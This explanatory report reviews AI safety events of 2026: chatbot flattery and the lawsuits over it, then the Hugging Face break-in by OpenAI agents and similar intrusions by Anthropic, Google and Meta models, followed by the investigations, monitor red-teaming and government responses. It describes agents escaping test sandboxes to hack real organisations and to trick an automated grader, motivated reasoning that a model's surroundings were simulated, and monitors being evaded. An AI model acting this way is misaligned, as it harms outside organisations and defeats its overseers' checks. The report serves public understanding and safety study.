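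Chatbots that flatter people don't always mislead them. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give away. Talking to an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial inclinations, although 82% of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. The chatbot flattered people but also gave them useful information. When the researchers instructed it to flatter more, this benefit almost disappeared, and people found it slightly less useful. Developers may therefore have less commercial reason to increase flattery than critics fear. But these were short conversations about single decisions, and the worst allegations against chatbots involve people in distress who talked to them at length.

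### Deaths, delusions and the lawsuits

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who took his own life at 16 in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT at length (Edwards, 2025). Other families and users have since sued, and some allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions. A death that follows such conversations does not show that the chatbot caused it, since people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help.

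OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. Microsoft had identified long conversations as a problem two and a half years earlier. Sydney's hostility differed from a poor response to someone in crisis, but in both cases the model strayed from its intended behaviour as the conversation went on.

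OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts and, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, cut inadequate responses by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations. Yet in May 2026 OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further work on recognising danger that emerges gradually, so the earlier changes had not fully solved the problem.

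User ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases, Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people at first rated the conversations highly, so a developer that trained on their ratings would reward the behavior that harmed them.

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. The eight states allege that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Their claims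 rest on consumer protection law (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating possible consumer protection violations.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August and said it wanted to work with states on rules for all AI companies.

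*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Liability on that scale would give developers a strong reason to prevent harm to users. The states' lawsuits could also force OpenAI to produce documents showing what it knew about ChatGPT's agreeableness. But they may discourage other companies from publishing anything as frank as OpenAI's 2025 review, in which the company admitted that it released a model after its own testers had expressed doubts.

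### Laws on companion chatbots and fake nudes

Two states had already passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to have a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be children to take a break. The California law allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

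These reminders interrupt long conversations, as Microsoft's cap did, but they don't make the model more reliable hours into one. Starting in July 2027, California's law will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will be hard to interpret without the number of conversations in which someone needed help.

The EU moved quickly against a more visible harm. In early 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. By July the EU had amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and applies from December 2, 2026.

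It probably helped that anyone could see what was wrong with the images and few people wanted to defend them. But agreement on this harm did not make the rules stricter overall. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

### What could help with stronger systems

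Age checks, hotline referrals and app bans can protect people from particular products, but they reveal very little about how to align a stronger system. Work on flattery is more likely to help, because flattery is a small example of a system pursuing approval when its developers wanted it to be useful. Approval and usefulness could diverge further as AI systems take on work that people can't easily check. Someone can often tell when a chatbot is overpraising their poem, but may have no idea whether a long program is safe to run.

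Some of the methods should transfer to stronger systems. Developers can test models under sustained pressure, compare what users like with what turns out to help them, and check whether a model's reasoning contradicts its answer. This last check depends on the model writing down what it is really doing, which a stronger system might not do. A rule that lets testers block a release based on a suspicion could be more durable, provided managers respect it when a release is commercially important.

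Many people would object to judging these measures by their value for future systems, because a teenager in crisis needs protection now, and so does a woman whose photograph a stranger has turned into a fake nude. A law that protects them is worth having even if nobody learns anything about alignment from it, though it doesn't replace work on stronger systems. Sometimes a measure can also help with that work. If the states won a settlement that required OpenAI to test its models in long conversations and publish the results, it would protect current users and give researchers evidence about whether repairs last.

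## The 2026 Hugging Face hack and what AI developers changed

Chatbots harm people through conversation, but AI agents can also harm people who have never used them. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models escaped their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot", and it is the closest thing yet to a warning shot about misaligned AI. The models obtained only limited private data, but they pursued their task in a way that OpenAI did not intend or notice.

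### The signs OpenAI missed

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the internet when it should have had no access. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation, closed the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume. The leaders in charge did not understand how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was. They repaired the service without finding out why the agents were misusing it, and within days the agents got out again.

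Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on July 16. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. It realised on July 20 that its models were responsible, and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

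### How one disclosure uncovered others

Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so the break-ins might never have been discovered without the review.

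Irregular had also run tests for Meta and Google. Meta disclosed a break-in on August 5, and Irregular attributed it to the problem Anthropic had described a week earlier. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. One supplier's mistake had therefore affected several developers, as one manufacturer's reactor design had affected several nuclear plants, but this time one company's disclosure helped expose the problem at others.

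Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while it was collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet begun. The case was a break-in from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed because it overlooked a set of records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

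The table shows how long each disclosure took. The dates for Meta, Google and the Medicare portal come from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), and a dash marks a date missing from that timeline.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When others learned of it | Time from event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | About 10 days |
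| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | July 24 | Victims from July 27, public July 30 | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| Meta: one company | — | — | August 5 | — |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | Public September 9 | More than 7 months |
| Google: three companies | May | — | Public September 18 | About 4 months |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | — | Public September 24 | 14 weeks |
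| Anthropic: false tip to police | July 18 | Late September | Police October 7, public October 9 | Almost 12 weeks |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack fastest, but the victim had already raised the alarm. Outsiders also prompted some of the other disclosures. Google confirmed its cases after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare statistics portal and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. His government said no personal information had been accessed.

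On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. It found no sign that they had compromised the sites. The same day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

The false tip to Philadelphia police was less serious, but it shows how a model can do something nobody wanted without breaking its instructions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to do example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder and told police that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions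 barred it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms.

Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter stopped an AI model's false tip about an unsolved homicide before it reached detectives. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases, some on government websites, and rates them as much less severe than the break-ins.

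Much faster detection was possible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, according to its *Incident Report*. It contained the problem within about an hour and published an account a week later. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so it had more reason than the developers to watch what the agents sent out.

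In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not started its review until OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The criticism is fair, but the episode is also good evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt another to review its own conduct. Anthropic said OpenAI's announcement prompted its review, and the dates are consistent with that.

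### What caused the break-ins

OpenAI promised a technical report within days of the hack, according to Fortune (2026), and published it on August 26. The company found faults in both its models and its testing. Some of the 898 test problems may have been impossible, as none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. In an earlier training run, models had increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training had rewarded this. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

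OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the protections it uses in its products. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. The monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of failure.

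Anthropic got an important part of its first diagnosis wrong. In July it described the break-ins by its models as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning the models often called the internet a simulation. Six weeks later, after a more careful study, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

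Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said when it made strong claims about what Claude believed. When researchers tested one of Anthropic's new monitors on the incident, it also accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, and it raised no alarm. A separate monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

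Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on the causes of this sort of behaviour. Researchers trained a model on 80 exercises in which models could earn rewards by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the details OpenAI had published. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

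This harm clearly added to technical knowledge. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic the material for a controlled experiment, and both companies now see flawed training exercises as an important cause. They still can't explain everything. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common over the training runs it checked.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also have learned this sooner. Both already knew that models cheat to earn rewards, and Anthropic had described milder forms of the Mythos 5 behaviour when it released earlier models. In May 2026, METR had published 44 cases in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Those cases were near misses or caused minor harm, and they did not lead either company to watch its hacking tests closely.

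### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, collected data they requested and made staff available to answer questions. They took no payment.

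The investigators worked under considerable limits. They looked mostly at July 7–13, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, and it commented on their emphasis and tone. They said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

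Forlini reports that OpenAI asked for the inquiry to cover only this one week. The narrow scope is a serious weakness because it kept the investigators from examining why nothing came of the warning in May and whether OpenAI's repairs would work, the two things an outsider would most want to check. The NTSB, by contrast, decides for itself what to investigate when an aircraft crashes. Forlini adds that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions it had given the models and was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published.

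Even this short inquiry improved the public account. The investigators told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting them. Early coverage had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers. The investigators' account is more worrying for alignment, because it means the agents were trying to deceive the system that judged their work.

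METR wants such investigations to become routine, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would log every incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have models retrained without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

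Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. It also lets employees share confidential information. Members of Congress have asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full. But the developer still has to agree to the inquiry, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

### What the developers changed

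Both companies announced many changes, but outsiders can confirm only a few. In the table, "done" means the change was visible to the public, "unverified" means the company says it made the change but no outside check is public, and "promised" means the company has not finished the change.

| Change | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success, on its latest models | OpenAI | Unverified; some work was resuming by late August, with the largest planned run still on hold |
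| Paused training of its most advanced models in late September | OpenAI | Unverified |
| Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 | OpenAI | Done |
| Monitors models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Unverified |
| Expects staff to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI | Unverified |
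| Automatic shutdown in severe cases | OpenAI | Promised |
| Paused hacking tests and riskier training | Anthropic | Unverified; most had resumed by August 31 |
| Blocks attempts to escape from tests in real time | Anthropic | Unverified |
| New rules for outside firms that test its models | Anthropic | Unverified |
| Switched off live internet access in internal tests | Anthropic | Unverified; lasts until its monitoring proves reliable |
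| Independent investigation by METR | Anthropic | Promised, with an agreement signed |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Employees of several developers | Done, but it asks for tools that others must help to build |

Many of these changes address causes that the investigations found. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm that a task is solvable, and to tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task seems broken, and has written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can halt a run. OpenAI's rules are the most likely of these changes to remain useful with stronger systems.

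METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the monitoring system that OpenAI had in place on July 21. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid it. According to OpenAI, its monitors already covered many of its most advanced training runs before the hack, but not the tests in which the models broke out. This evidence shows that the old system had gaps, but not how well the new one works.

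It is even harder to tell whether safety work received more people and money. In April, before it knew about any of the break-ins, Anthropic began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. OpenAI reports that it reassigned staff and is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring, but it gives no figures for either. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. Without figures from before and after the hack, outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's resources grew.

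The changes also had other causes. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month in April and flagged problems in more than 10% of the exercises. Some improvement would probably have come anyway, but the hack seems to have sped it up and extended it to tests that both companies had neglected.

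### Whether newer models are better aligned

The best evidence of improvement comes from replaying the incidents with newer models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models also showed the least biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic thinks better training exercises may be responsible, since more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in an experiment.

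The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed its own incident and published the results in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

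Awareness of being tested could by itself make a model seem much safer. Suppose an older model attacks in 50% of test runs and a newer one in 20%. If the newer model suspects a test in 60% of runs and always behaves well when it does, it still attacks in half of the remaining runs. It would be as dangerous as the older model whenever it thought the situation was real.

Anthropic's replay suggests that awareness of being in a simulation can also make models behave worse. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back on the real internet, but their statements are not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation when it attacked real companies.

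Another reason for doubt comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it thinks the test is a simulation. By that standard, a rate of 30% is still alarming, though clearly better than 80%.

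METR reached a similarly mixed verdict in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's report covered events only up to July 15. Nine days later, Anthropic discovered that its models had been breaking into other organisations since at least April, which gives some support to METR's doubts.

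If models' limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as they improve unless alignment improves too. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to share this worry. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These fears are weaker evidence than a published test, but they come from people with access to unreleased models.

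### Short pauses and continued releases

A week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, employees of the leading developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

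The letter's signatories ask for the means to slow down if this becomes necessary, but the letter does not commit anyone to doing so. OpenAI's statement about it, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places that need "at some point in the future". The hack may have encouraged people to sign, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also cites a summer of unsettling leaps in model capabilities. Still, it is unusual for senior people at rival companies to agree publicly that they may need to slow down together. Axios describes their difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma in which no developer can risk slowing down alone, much like the race that Tan analysed.

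OpenAI reported that its pause caused significant expense and research delays, and Anthropic kept some of its riskier training on hold for weeks. But at the start of September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Nine days later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Neon third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had thus moved on to a newer version of Astra within about two months of delaying GPT-6.1.

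The releases suggest that competition limits how long a company will wait, and METR's measurements imply that the length of tasks models can handle grows by almost half in two months. But the releases don't prove that the companies ignored the warning. A short delay can be worthwhile if a developer uses it to fix something, and new models can be safer than the ones they replace.

Delaying a release also does little to prevent failures like the Hugging Face hack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If developers withhold their strongest models from the public out of fear but continue to train and use them, the controls inside the company will matter more than the release date.

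## How governments responded to the 2026 incidents

Outsiders find it hard to check the controls inside an AI company. In autumn 2026 the US government persuaded developers to promise independent audits and told them to report incidents, but it passed no law requiring either. It also put intelligence and defence officials in charge of much of this work. These officials could bring expertise and authority to AI safety, or make it another part of the contest with China.

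### The accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that developers of the most advanced models agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
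2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone has fixed the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the first three and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

These steps address some of what went wrong at OpenAI. A team responsible for following up on problems might have pressed the company's leaders about the warning in May. An outside auditor could have examined the early warnings that OpenAI excluded from its independent investigation. The board committee resembles INPO's practice of taking an unresolved problem at a nuclear plant to the utility's directors.

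But INPO's members risk trouble with their insurer if they ignore it, while the accord has no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. One engineering professor told the reporters that the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society replied that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk.

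The signatories acknowledged that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense. For now, the US is keeping to self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

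On October 4, Trump named four officials to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists them as Clayton; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force has no budget or legal authority of its own.

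The Force issued a demand within a week anyway. On October 9 Anthropic told the Force about its models' visa applications and other unintended actions. The Force's leaders responded that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that refused. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. A company that ignored the demand would not be breaking a new law, but it would risk angering the president, which matters to companies that sell to the government.

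The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's restrictions. According to the White House, the members discussed no new laws or rules. They asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. Its subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", the last of which is close to alignment (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

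Three federal agencies published their voluntary guidance on control incidents the next day, according to Hoefer. On November 12, Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Until those standards exist and Congress makes them binding, developers' main legal duties to report in the US come from state laws with high thresholds.

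### How far AI has become a security issue

The Force's October statement called reporting a "critical national security obligation". This is the language of securitization, but securitization occurs only if the audience accepts that language and exceptional measures follow.

Security officials lead the work. Clayton chairs the Force, and DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the head of American intelligence now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The Force does not include CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts say the Force could struggle without CISA when dealing with the companies that run these systems. Still, two of the four leaders head civilian agencies. Clayton also used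 to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces rules on what companies must tell investors, and that experience is useful for overseeing incident reports.

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. The Force told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and with the organisations its models had affected, and the guidance on control incidents is public even though the NSA helped write it. But experts have urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more information with the public, as it did under its old name (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Michael's reporting system will be a better test. If outside researchers can't see even redacted reports, officials will learn about failures but the people best able to study them won't.

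There is little sign of exceptional powers over dangerous models. The Force can't legally stop a company from training or releasing one, and on the day of the accord Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. He described its development as a race with China that would have no "second place". In Tan's model, this winner-takes-all assumption gives each side a strong reason to deploy first.

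The US and China have cooperated a little. A week before the accord, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help if an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese company's systems, because Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. But Trump told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, because the US was ahead.

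So far, the US has securitized AI only in part. Officials describe incidents as threats to national security, but the rivalry with China that makes AI a security matter is also their reason for leaving developers mostly unregulated. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes this pattern.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has used a much stronger security power against one developer, but for trying to limit the military's use of its model, not for losing control of it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger military systems. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The dispute began months before the Hugging Face hack.

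The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Commanders who rely on software in combat need to know that its maker can't alter it or make it refuse a task during an operation. There is also a democratic case for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove the officials who decide how to defend the country but not a company's executives.

In Anthropic's defense, companies often decline to supply products for uses they think are dangerous. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought elsewhere without declaring the company a risk. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements.

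The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

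The majority's reasoning could be bad for alignment. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model already in use has to be able to change it, restrict it or switch it off. If courts and officials treat this ability as a security risk, developers that want military contracts have a reason to give it up. Military engineers could do the job instead, but only if they understood the model as well as the people who trained it. A more basic problem is that the developer and the user in this case wanted different things, and better alignment methods can't settle which of them should prevail.

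The dispute may also make developers less candid, because a company that fears being targeted by the government will hesitate to volunteer bad news. In a filing before its public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that government bodies might selectively target it over its policy positions, with investigations, licensing restrictions or action against its employees' visas (Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Companies list many remote risks in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that the government plans to do this.

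### Attacks as a reason to build stronger AI

Cyberattacks can make governments want more capable AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and that they had succeeded in a few cases. It believed the Chinese state was behind them. Anthropic asked whether it should keep developing such models, and concluded that defenders needed them too. Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence.

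That argument became more persuasive in autumn 2026. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com. It had been receiving fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, though nobody has established how many. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

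Defenders have a good case for using AI. They must find and repair weaknesses in an enormous amount of old software, and they don't have enough skilled people to do it by hand. Attackers can already download capable models and would still have them if every leading developer stopped work.

Defenders don't necessarily need stronger models as fast as possible. The British agency said that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many victims probably needed help installing updates more than they needed a new model. The advantage of a stronger model also doesn't last long. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

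Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious weaknesses that earlier models missed, and defenders who have it can repair 150 of them a month. The number left for attackers to use depends on how long they have to wait for a model that is equally good:

| Defenders' head start | Weaknesses repaired | Weaknesses left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 900 | 100 |
| 2 months | 300 | 700 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 |

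In this example, defenders benefit from their head start and from repairing weaknesses quickly. They would do better still if they could repair 300 weaknesses a month, which might only take more staff. The need for defence is therefore a good reason to give defenders early access to models and to pay for repairs. It is a weaker reason to hurry the next model, which would find more weaknesses that attackers could also use once they caught up. If developers in several countries hurry for the same reason, each may also have less time to make its models safe.

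Using AI for cyber defence also creates alignment risks. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and anyone who builds AI for cyber defence has to run similar tests. A defensive agent also needs wide access to the network it protects, so a misaligned one would not need to break in.

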